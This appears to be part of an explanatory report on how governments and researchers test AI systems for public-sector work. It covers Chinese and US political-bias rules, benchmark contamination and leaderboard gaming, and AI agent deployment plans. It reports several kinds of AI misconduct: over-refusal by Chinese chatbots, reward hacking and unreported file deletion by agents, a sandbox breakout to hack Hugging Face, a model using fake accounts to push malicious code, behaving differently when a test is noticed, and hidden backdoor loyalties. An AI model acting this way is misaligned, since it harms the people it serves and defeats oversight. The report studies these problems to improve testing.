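Such a model would reach 90 percent by luck only about three times in 100. The bigger weakness is that a single total score covers 31 risks. Fifty questions on ethnic hatred would make up 2.5 percent of a bank of 2,000, so a model could fail all of them and still score about 97.5 percent. Macaulay's examination for India had the same weakness, and the remedy is again a minimum mark for each part.

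### Failing without a reason

Under the 2024 document, a company could hire an outside agency to assess its model, or assess the model itself and have three responsible people sign the report. The regulator also ran its own tests. A July 2024 *Financial Times* report, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, describes officials testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies with batches of questions, many of them about President Xi Jinping and other sensitive subjects.

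An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that a team from the regulator carried out the audit in the company's conference room. The model failed, and the reason "wasn't very clear", so the company asked its competitors what to do. The model passed the second time after "a bit of guessing and adjusting", and the whole process took months.

This is one anonymous account, but other companies also seem to have prepared as if they didn't know what to expect. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report from the same month, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and list 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Even the lower figures are ten times the minimum in the standard. Woo later reported in the same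 newspaper that specialised agencies now help companies pass. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* compares them to test-preparation services, which were already familiar to candidates for the Indian Civil Service examination in the 1870s.

The regulator has good reason to keep its questions secret, since companies would otherwise train their models on the answers, but much less reason to hide why a model failed. It could name the risks that caused the failure without revealing any questions, and the company could then correct the fault instead of changing everything that might have given offence.

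A company that has to guess is likely to make its model too cautious, and CEIAS found such behaviour. In April 2026 its researcher asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. On politically sensitive topics, Moonshot's Kimi gave official Chinese positions instead of discussing the country in question in about one in three answers, and DeepSeek did so in about one in four. For example, a question about human rights in Estonia could produce a statement about China. Across the ten topics with the most such answers, the average rate was 24 percent in English and 59 percent in Chinese.

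These figures are rough because an AI model scored the answers and each model got each question only once per language. The regulations can't be the whole explanation, because Alibaba's Qwen has to meet the same rules but its rate was about 14 percent in both languages. The test probably misses much of the problem. CEIAS thinks companies write the "ordinary" questions themselves, so a company could meet the 5 percent limit with questions about cooking and rivers while its model refuses harmless questions about elections.

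### Examination papers for machines

Chinese developers also score their models on C-Eval, a benchmark of 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, including Marxism, Mao Zedong Thought and the civil service examination. Huang, Bai and colleagues report in *C-EVAL* that they took most of the questions from mock examination papers and some from real university examinations. They avoided national examination papers because these circulate so widely online that models may already have trained on them.

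Chinese benchmark designers borrowed one question from a mock civil service paper in Hebei province, according to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. The question presents an argument by supporters of Taiwanese independence: everyone under the jurisdiction of the People's Republic is Chinese, the Taiwanese are not under its jurisdiction, so they are not Chinese. The candidate has to find another argument with the same flaw. The right answer is roughly that successful people have to eat, I am not successful, so I don't have to eat. The question is plainly political, but a supporter of independence who had studied logic could answer it correctly.

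China Media Project also points out that in C-Eval's published results ChatGPT scored higher on Party ideology than a model from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI. This isn't evidence of loyalty to the Party, because ChatGPT was a stronger model in general. It answered 51 percent of all questions correctly, compared with 44 percent for the better of Tsinghua's two models and 25 percent for guessing. Another Chinese model, MiniMax, scored 73.5 percent on Mao Zedong Thought, compared with ChatGPT's 60.7 percent. These scores measure how much doctrine a model has absorbed from its training data, not whether it will repeat that doctrine to a user who hasn't asked for it.

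Systems also sometimes withhold facts they contain. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders (RSF) describes asking DeepSeek's chatbot to list Chinese Nobel laureates. The chatbot named several scientists, but the whole text vanished as it began to write "Liu", the surname of the dissident Liu Xiaobo. CEIAS cites a study that found sensitive facts in DeepSeek's written reasoning that the final answer left out or reworded.

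Developers can change the views in a model's open-ended answers by changing its training. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model further on state-scripted text. The original model's answers described China as an autocracy. After 64,000 examples, they described it as democratic and invoked the Party's idea of "people's democracy". A multiple-choice exam on Party theory might not have distinguished the two versions, because both could have picked the official answer when asked for it.

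China's official test comes closer to measuring behaviour than C-Eval does. The Chinese government wants to control the chatbot answers that the public reads, so testing those answers suits its purpose. But an AI agent that decides benefit claims also takes actions. It could explain the law on equal treatment perfectly and still refuse one group's claims more often, much as a Ming official could write an orthodox essay and then neglect his district.

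### The American rule

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued instructions for applying it on 11 December 2025 in memorandum M-26-04. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, sets out two principles for the language models that agencies buy:

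- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must not slant its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

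Agencies must request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model (typically covering its training, known risks and benchmark scores), guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more can ask about the model's standing instructions and content filters, and about the vendor's own tests for bias. It can also ask whether any training took place abroad and whether the vendor changed the model to satisfy a foreign government. A vendor that had tuned its model to pass China's test would have to disclose this if it answered truthfully.

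The penalties are contractual. Agencies should make the requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a standard clause that gives the vendor notice and time to fix the problem. After that, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or seek termination. The vendor must also confirm every year that the system still complies.

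### What the memorandum leaves unmeasured

M-26-04 contains no test questions or pass mark, and it doesn't say what counts as an ideological dogma. Two vendors could each design a bias test that their own model passes, and an agency would have no common scale for comparing the results. The Energy Department goes further by requiring accuracy thresholds and tests before a system is put into use. But its contract clause calls the sets of test questions both "Contractor provided" and "Government-defined", so it's unclear who writes them.

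The neutrality principle also depends partly on what developers intended, and a model can acquire a slant that nobody intended. The researchers in Fortune's article put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. They rated the Chinese answer from Claude Sonnet, made by the American company Anthropic, as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than the English one 68.8 percent of the time. The memorandum partly allows for this by saying that agencies will sometimes need benchmarks in several languages.

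A larger gap is the lack of attention to a model's actions, since nearly everything in the memorandum concerns what a model writes in response to a prompt. The Energy Department's clause has the contractor acknowledge that AI outputs are "advisory only", so the clause was not written for an agent that decides claims itself.

The memorandum mentions one method that an examiner could extend to decisions. In a prompt-pair test, the examiner gives a model two prompts that differ only in a political detail and compares the answers. For a benefits agent, the pair could be two identical claims, one from a member of a left-wing group and one from a member of a right-wing group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 1,000 pairs the agent refuses only the left-wing claimant 30 times and only the right-wing claimant 10 times. The gap in refusal rates is:

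(30 − 10) ÷ 1,000 = 2 percentage points

If the agent were neutral, the 40 split decisions should divide about evenly. A division at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance in only about 2 of 1,000 such tests.

### The case for documents

The memorandum has a sensible defence. A government is entitled to insist that the tools it buys are accurate and serve the public without partisanship. The rule covers only what federal agencies purchase, and it expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Many vendors resell another developer's model and can't supply details the developer keeps private. Needs also differ, and Vought notes that truthfulness matters more than political neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. An official list of questions would also have to define which answers counted as neutral, which would give whoever held power a say in the answers,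 a risk that China's test illustrates.

These are good reasons not to write an official answer key, but they don't justify leaving out a common test. A prompt-pair test needs no answer key, because it only checks whether a model treats two similar cases alike. OMB could publish a method and the largest allowed difference between a model's paired responses without ruling on any political question.

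Without a measure, officials also have a lot of discretion. The order's title names the ideology that the administration dislikes, and a vendor could reasonably conclude that slanting its model the other way is less likely to cost it money. A vague standard with a serious penalty puts an American vendor in a position similar to that of the company in Hangzhou, although the American vendor risks losing only its government business and must be given a chance to correct the fault.

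According to The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, officials at the US State and Commerce departments have quietly given Chinese models standardised questions in Chinese and English and scored how closely the answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's line.

### The two systems compared

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | Generative AI services for the public | Language models that federal agencies buy |
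| Who sets the questions | Companies, and the regulator for its own checks | Usually the vendor, if anyone |
| What is public | The standard, but not the regulator's questions | The memorandum, but there is no common test |
| Pass mark | 90% acceptable answers, plus limits on refusals | None |
| Penalty for failing | The service can't launch | Loss of payment or of the contract |
| What officials examine | Answers and company records | Vendors' documents, and sometimes test results |

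In both countries, the companies being tested supply much of the test. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek also helped draft the Chinese standard. Margolis and colleagues described the same conflict of interest in professional licensing.

China's test is more precise, but much of it measures conformity, which doesn't help a benefits claimant. The American principles are closer to what a claimant needs, because an agent that gets facts wrong or favours one party's supporters shouldn't decide anyone's income. A certifier could apply published thresholds like China's to accuracy and equal treatment, and write the test questions itself.

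### Hidden loyalties

Both governments are looking for bias that shows in a model's answers, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a company's leader or a senior official who controls a model's training could make it secretly loyal to them. The model would behave normally, pass its tests and spread through the government, then help that person seize power when an opportunity came. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse, and fewer people would be in a position to refuse if AI systems did that work.

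This concerns obedience to the law, one of the three things that people call loyalty in a civil servant. A model with a hidden loyalty might express any political opinion or none. In a benefits office, it might handle nearly every claim correctly but lose the files of people who had sued its maker, or delay payments in certain districts before an election.

A questionnaire could reveal a crude loyalty of this kind. An examiner could ask a model to assess its maker's products and a rival's, or give it matched claims from the company's supporters and critics. This might also uncover unintended favouritism. But a model trained to conceal a loyalty would give the expected answer to any direct question about it, as a spy would have before a loyalty board in 1947.

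Hidden behaviour may also depend on a trigger that the examiner never happens to use. Suppose that one claim in 10,000 contains the trigger, and the examiner tests the agent on 1,000 claims drawn at random. The chance that the trigger appears at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.095

The examiner would miss the trigger about nine times in ten, while an agent that decided a million claims a year would encounter it about 100 times. If the trigger were a code word that only the patron knew, even a much larger random sample would probably not contain it.

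Political details irrelevant to a task can affect a model's work. CEIAS cites research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19 percent of the time. Politically sensitive context, such as saying the code was for use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe security flaws by up to 50 percent. This could be a side effect of political training, so it doesn't prove that anyone planted a hidden loyalty. But a list of political questions would not have found the problem, because it appeared in the model's code.

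The Chinese standard tells companies to check their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off, and to deal with any they find. Assessors verify this by reading the company's technical plans and records of the checks. The standard gives no test or pass mark for backdoors, and the records would be weak evidence if the company's own leaders had installed one. M-26-04 doesn't mention backdoors. Its optional questions about standing instructions and later modifications could uncover a loyalty written into the instructions. A loyalty built in through training would lie in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the memorandum advises agencies to avoid demanding the weights where they can.

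To check for hidden loyalties, an examiner would need a record of everyone who could alter the model's training, and independent specialists with access to the model itself. The examiner should also test the agent on cases where a hidden loyalty could affect its decision, such as a claim from a critic of the minister or an informal request from the vendor to favour someone. None of these checks could rule out a well-hidden loyalty.

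## AI benchmarks: leaked questions, special test versions and models that notice the test

Political tests are only a small part of AI testing. Developers publish benchmark scores with most new models, and buyers read them much as employers read candidates' exam results. Some benchmark questions come from real civil service exams.

### Models on civil service papers

*LogiQA* (2020) is a set of logic questions from China's National Civil Servants Examination. Its compilers collected 13,918 questions from the official website, then removed those that didn't have exactly four options or that relied on a picture or table. *AGIEval* (2023) reused this material in a benchmark of 8,062 questions from examinations for people, including university entrance and law papers. It left out open-ended questions because only human experts could mark them consistently. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities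 of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) combines logic questions from the Chinese examination with others from law and business school admission tests and Indian bank recruitment tests.

ChatGPT's 51 percent on C-Eval dates from an early version, and today's leading models are far stronger. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model's gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest. Such a model should seldom get a four-option logic puzzle wrong.

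A model that passes a civil service exam may not deserve the same trust as a clerk who passed it, because examiners leave out many abilities that nearly every adult has. A person who can find the flaw in an argument under time pressure can also count the people in a household and notice that the back of a form is blank. A model that can find the flaw may lack these simpler abilities. *GAOKAO-Eval* (2024), which gave models China's university entrance examination, found that people's scores follow the difficulty of the questions more predictably than models' scores do.

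A high score on one examination suggests that a model will do well on others. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) compared how models ranked on six examination benchmarks, including AGIEval and C-Eval. For five of them, every pair of rankings had a correlation above 0.7. The study concludes that examination ability is a distinct ability in models. If so, a benefits office that has seen an agent's result on one general written exam will learn little from giving it a second.

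*Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 articles from leading AI conferences to assess how well benchmarks support the claims based on them. It warns that if a benchmark has low construct validity, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading", and offers designers a checklist. The civil service questions in LogiQA may well measure logical reasoning. The inference from reasoning to office work is weak, especially because LogiQA's compilers removed the pictures and tables, which look most like the contents of a claimant's file.

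### Questions the model has already seen

The LogiQA questions were on a public website before anyone turned them into a benchmark. A model trained on text from the web may therefore have read the questions together with their answers. If it always answers the ones it has memorised correctly, its score will be:

score = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

An agent that gets a share *a* of unfamiliar questions right and has memorised a share *c* of the test scores *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c*. If it would get 70 percent of new questions right but has memorised 40 percent of the test, it scores 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.82, or 82 percent. With a pass mark of 80 percent, the office would accept an agent that gets three in ten new cases wrong.

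A developer can check for contamination by searching its training data for the test questions, though a simple search misses translated or reworded copies. Outsiders seldom have that data, but they can compare a model's scores on old questions with its scores on new ones. GAOKAO-Eval used each year's new examination papers and tested only models released before the examination date, so no model could have trained on the questions.

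A lower score on new questions isn't proof of contamination, because the new questions may be harder. An examiner can check for this with models whose training ended before either set appeared. In an invented example, the suspected model falls from 92 percent on the old set to 81 percent on the new one, while the other models fall from 78 to 75. The unexplained drop is (92 − 81) − (78 − 75) = 8 points. Economists used the same subtraction to study the Song reforms.

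Agents can also find answers during a test. NIST, the American standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information that it would not have in the real setting. NIST used an automated tool to search records of agents' work and had people confirm each case of successful cheating, though it may have missed some. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

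In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model gains from practising on questions like those in the test. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can enter a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They trained models with a fixed budget and varied the share of training material that came from the Arena. When that share rose from zero to 70 percent, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The Arena material gave little benefit on other tasks.

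This was closer to coaching than to a leak, because the training material did not consist of the test's own questions. But it would mislead a buyer much as a leak would, because the score doubled without a matching improvement elsewhere. Companies also had very unequal access to the practice material. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared less than a third.

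### Private attempts and special versions

Chatbot Arena uses a form of blind marking, since voters don't know which model wrote which answer. But its organisers let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025, and that Google tested 10 in the same period. The researchers found no academic laboratory that had tested any.

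Picking the best of several scores raises the published score even if every version is equally good. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were roughly 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 17-point lead means winning about 52 votes in 100. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

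The advantage grows with the number of attempts. If a margin of 21 points is the usual 95 percent margin, the typical error in one score is about 11 points. The best of 27 equally good versions would then beat its true rating, on average, by:

2.0 × 11 = 22 points

The researchers disclose that some of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and that they began the study after noticing that the site was showing one of Cohere's models to voters less often than rivals' models. The experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their good faith, because anyone with a model to enter could repeat it.

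"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Chatbot Arena publish every score and limit how many versions a company may test at once, for example to three. A certifier needs to limit resits too, because a substandard agent with a 5 percent chance of passing each attempt would have a 75 percent chance of passing at least once in 27 independent attempts.

A company can also enter a version that it does not release. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Users then noticed that the version in the Arena, which Meta had tuned for conversation, was not the one it had released. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the Arena version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The Arena's organisers said that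 Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model. When they added the released version, it came 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta's use of a special version was less deceitful than hiring Li Yinquan to sit the Shaanxi examination in another man's name, because Meta had labelled the version "experimental". The result for a buyer was similar, since the high score belonged to a model the buyer couldn't get. An examiner can avoid this problem by obtaining an agent the way an ordinary customer would. If the agent runs on the vendor's computers, though, the vendor can replace it the day after the test, so the examiner should also run some of the test cases through the live service from time to time and compare the answers.

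### Right once and right every time

Kelly and colleagues at Google tested how reliably models answer easy questions, while most benchmarks test whether a model can answer a question. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five AI models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be easy to explain and easy for people to answer, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. The final test has 544 questions. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that they form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as wording or layout.

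| How the researchers scored the answers | The five best of 18 models |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| At least one success in a family | 100% |
| Correct consistently, across repeated tries and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The best models could answer every family of questions at least some of the time, but they made occasional mistakes, apparently without much pattern. A model with an independent 97 percent chance of getting each answer right would get four in a row right 88.5 percent of the time (0.97⁴), which is close to the measured average. Weaker models did far worse, with consistent success as low as 18.6 percent.

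A benefits office needs the consistent figure because claimants with the same circumstances should get the same decision. If an agent decides each claim correctly with an independent chance of 97 percent, two identical claimants will get different decisions this often:

2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 5.8 percent

Errors also build up over a long task. An agent with a 97 percent chance of success on each of ten steps completes all ten correctly only 74 percent of the time. Real steps won't all be equally hard, and an agent may catch some of its own mistakes, but a single-try score on separate questions makes a long process look safer than it is.

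The test exaggerates how often models fail at simple work, because the researchers chose questions that a model had already got wrong. It also leaves out tools and long tasks. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less there than with text. This is still relevant to an office, because claimants send in photographs of payslips and scans of medical certificates, which an agent has to read before it can apply any rule.

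Consistency is not enough either, because an agent that misreads a regulation the same way every time would give identical claimants the same wrong decision.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

A candidate who copies answers in an examination may still do the job honestly, but an AI agent can find similar shortcuts in the job itself. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent passes the check on its work without doing the work properly. In December 2026 the safety-testing company Gray Swan began publishing how often different models do this. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 settings, with each variant run five times. One agent, told to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

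The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and press reports of its results.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

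Two Google models differ by more than 50 points, so an office can't rely on the maker's name. Averages can also hide failures that matter to a particular office. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score only 4 percent, but it would be useless to an office whose work resembled that scenario. Gray Swan doesn't publish its test items, so that they stay out of training data, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios are fair.

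Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that cheating on a small task predicts worse behaviour on a serious one. InternetUA cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later behaved badly in more serious ways. That supports the argument, but it doesn't show how much more harm a model with an 8 percent cheating rate would do in a benefits office than one with a 1 percent rate.

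Asking a model about its conduct after a test is a poor check for cheating. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, looked for actions that broke the rules or went outside the permitted scope of its cybersecurity tests. All five models cheated without being prompted to, and when asked about it later, they called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI used another AI model to find the cheating and treats its counts as lower bounds because that model may have missed some.

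Testing an agent alone may also be a poor guide to how it works with others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated. Having an AI reviewer reject the cheat helped only partly, as 34 percent of agents still cheated afterward.

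The cheating carried over to a new problem with no earlier work to look at. There, 70 percent of agents that had previously seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, and 2 percent of the others did. These were experimental tasks with automatic checks, and an office may review work more carefully. But if an office plans to run several agents that can read each other's files, its examiner should test them as a group and include one that cheats.

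### When a model notices the test

Knowing that they are being examined hardly helps candidates in a test of knowledge, because it doesn't give them the answers. But it matters a great deal in a test of conduct, because an official who refuses bribes in front of an inspector may still take them when the inspector is gone.

AI models have become better at noticing tests as their general abilities have grown, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Anthropic's investigations found that Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 were the most aware of their situation among its recent models. A model can notice a test without acting differently because of it.

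One of Anthropic's figures comes closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. cheema explains that investigators examined the model's internal workings during audits and that a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the investigators found a link between the model treating the situation as a test and a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude models. But cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say whether those choices were better or worse than those the model would otherwise have made, or by how much.

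This missing number determines what a good test result is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent breaks a rule in 10 percent of the cases it takes for real and never in cases it takes for a test. If it suspects a test in 95 percent of the examiner's cases but in only 10 percent of real claims, then:

violations in the test = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 percent

violations at work = 0.90 × 0.10 = 9 percent

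The examiner would underestimate the problem by a factor of 18. If the agent behaved the same way whether or not it suspected a test, the two rates would be equal and test recognition would do no harm. The examiner can't distinguish an agent that behaves this way from one that changes its behavior by counting violations in the test.

Nobody has shown that current models' behavior differs nearly this much between tests and real work, but one real case is already in dispute. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer, who had nothing to do with the test, to accept malicious code. Newer models behaved better in tests of similar situations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models did better because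 of improved training or because they noticed the test.

The incident also shows that it can be dangerous for a model to wrongly suspect a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An agent in a benefits office that mistook an odd claim for a test case might likewise treat a real claimant carelessly.

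Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because an agent that breaks the rules in a test has shown that it can break them. Conduct tests therefore give stronger grounds for failing an agent than for passing one, since an agent that follows the rules may be trustworthy or may have recognised the test.

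Probation is one answer to this weakness, and AI developers also watch their models in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and inside the company, simulated deployment and deliberate attempts to provoke failures. In such monitoring, one AI model usually reads another's actions and written reasoning. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, so an office should not assume it can leave every doubt to the trial period.

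### Testing software more often than people

The best reply to all these problems is that an examiner can test software in ways that are impossible with a person. The Qing court could make the Jiangnan candidates retake the examination, but it couldn't make them forget the first one. An examiner can reset an AI agent before each test, give it the same claim a hundred times, then change one detail and repeat the process. The examiner can also replace old questions with new ones every month.

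Repetition deals well with luck. The Arena's margins of about 20 points would shrink to about 5 with sixteen times as many votes, and two identical models would then be unlikely to end up 17 points apart. It also exposes erratic mistakes, which a single sitting tends to miss. An office can even use repetition in its daily work. If an agent makes independent mistakes on 3 percent of yes-or-no decisions, running it three times on each claim and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to:

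3 × 0.03² × 0.97 + 0.03³ = 0.26 percent

Fresh questions deal well with contamination and with vendors who have tuned an agent to last year's test. But they take human work as well as computing. Kelly and colleagues wrote 321 questions that met their criteria and ended up with 136 families, and GAOKAO-Eval needed experienced teachers to mark open-ended answers. An office that wants realistic claims will need experienced officials to write them and agree on the correct decisions.

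Repetition helps much less against an error that the agent makes every time. If a blurred payslip makes an agent read 1,800 as 1,300, it may do so on all three runs, and the majority answer will be wrong. Even 10,000 test cases will not show how an agent treats real claimants if it recognises every case as a test. To find that out, the examiner needs to compare the agent's conduct in the test with its conduct on cases that are hard to tell from ordinary work, preferably real claims that an official decides independently.

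## How governments now check AI agents before giving them work

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of its federal government's sectors, services and operations within two years. The aim is "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Some of these agents would therefore hold public authority themselves instead of advising an official who does.

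### The Emirates' two-year target

Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, oversees the project, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce that carries it out. The Cabinet decides which services change first and has approved a first-phase list covering services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. Each ministry must form a team, headed by its minister, to move at least half of its work to AI agents, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*.

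The four categories describe who a service is for, not how much harm a wrong decision could do, so renewing a trade licence and cutting off a family's income could both appear on the list. Neither announcement gives a rule for deciding which tasks are safe to hand over or mentions a test that an agent must pass before it starts work.

The ministers' teams also set the targets and the indicators for judging the change. The government will assess ministers on how well and how fast they adopt AI agents. Even an honest minister is therefore a poor choice of examiner, because holding back a faulty agent would protect the public but could worsen the minister's own assessment.

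As a safeguard, the plan has ministries introduce agents in phases and assess their performance as they go. A new federal guide to digital projects also recommends feasibility studies and pilots. This amounts to probation without an entry examination, and ministers who must reach 50 percent have little reason to fail an agent. The Cabinet has been more careful about medicine, ordering a federal law on AI in health care that will cover licensing, accreditation, safety standards and legal liability. A similar law could cover agents that decide benefits and permits.

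Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government* (2026) reports that Al Gergawi had presented the framework to more than 400 senior officials by 20 May. According to Middle East AI News (2026), the government unveiled its first four working agents that month, and in June 50 federal bodies began 90-day sprints to build their own. These earlier phases dealt with transactions such as tax audits and procurement, and in August the project extended to policymaking. More than 100 officials attended a workshop under the slogan "Human leads, AI enables", which doesn't specify what the human must check (ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026)). Dubai, one of the seven emirates, has a separate programme that will assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 of its government bodies, according to The National's *Dubai launches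 agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026).

On 25 November the federal Cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform called FedAI. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists the strategy's targets, which include halving the time that government operations take and improving the "quality and accuracy" of their results by 90 percent. The second target is unclear. It may mean removing nine errors in ten, so that an office that now decides 92 percent of cases correctly would cut its error rate from 8 percent to 0.8 percent. It can't mean a 90 percent rise in the share of correct decisions, because that would take the same office to about 175 percent. Whatever the target means, somebody would first have to measure how many mistakes officials make today.

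FedAI will also let government bodies share their agents to reduce costs. Sharing would make a thorough test cheaper for each office, but an untested agent's faults would spread to every office that used it.

### A title in Albania and an identity in Estonia

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella "minister" for public procurement. Diella had begun that year as an assistant on the government's online services portal. Rama said it would free public tenders from corruption, but there is no known test it had to pass before the appointment.

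The title of minister gave the system less power than it implied. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a person was still legally accountable for it. But a title can make people trust a system, and a bidder who loses a contract may find it harder to dispute a decision made by a "minister" than one made by a piece of software.

Using Diella also can't remove corruption from procurement on its own. Diella has no reason to take bribes or favour relatives, but the people who write its instructions and choose its data might. A prompt-pair test could check for this by comparing Diella's responses to matched bids from companies with and without political connections.

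Estonia plans to give AI agents digital identities. An official can use an identity to see which agent took an action and on whose behalf, and so trace a bad decision and shut off the right agent. An identity doesn't show whether an agent is competent, but it would still help with certification, because a certificate has to apply to one particular agent. If the identity changed whenever the maker replaced the underlying model, an office could see that the old certificate no longer applied.

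### What American and European rules require

The United States and the European Union both have rules for AI that affects people's rights. The Office of Management and Budget issued the American rules to federal agencies in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21, which calls these systems "high-impact". The EU's AI Act calls them "high-risk" and covers private companies as well as governments. Both sets of rules apply to software that decides benefit claims.

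| | United States: M-25-21 | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which benefits systems the rules cover | Those whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Those that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits |
| What must happen before use | Tests that reflect expected real-world results, and a written impact assessment | Tests against measures and thresholds set in advance, along with risk management, technical documents and human oversight |
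| Who does the checking | The agency, including a reviewer who did not help develop the system | The provider, while the public authority assesses the effect on fundamental rights |
| What follows failure | The agency must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver | The provider must correct or withdraw the system, and can face a fine |
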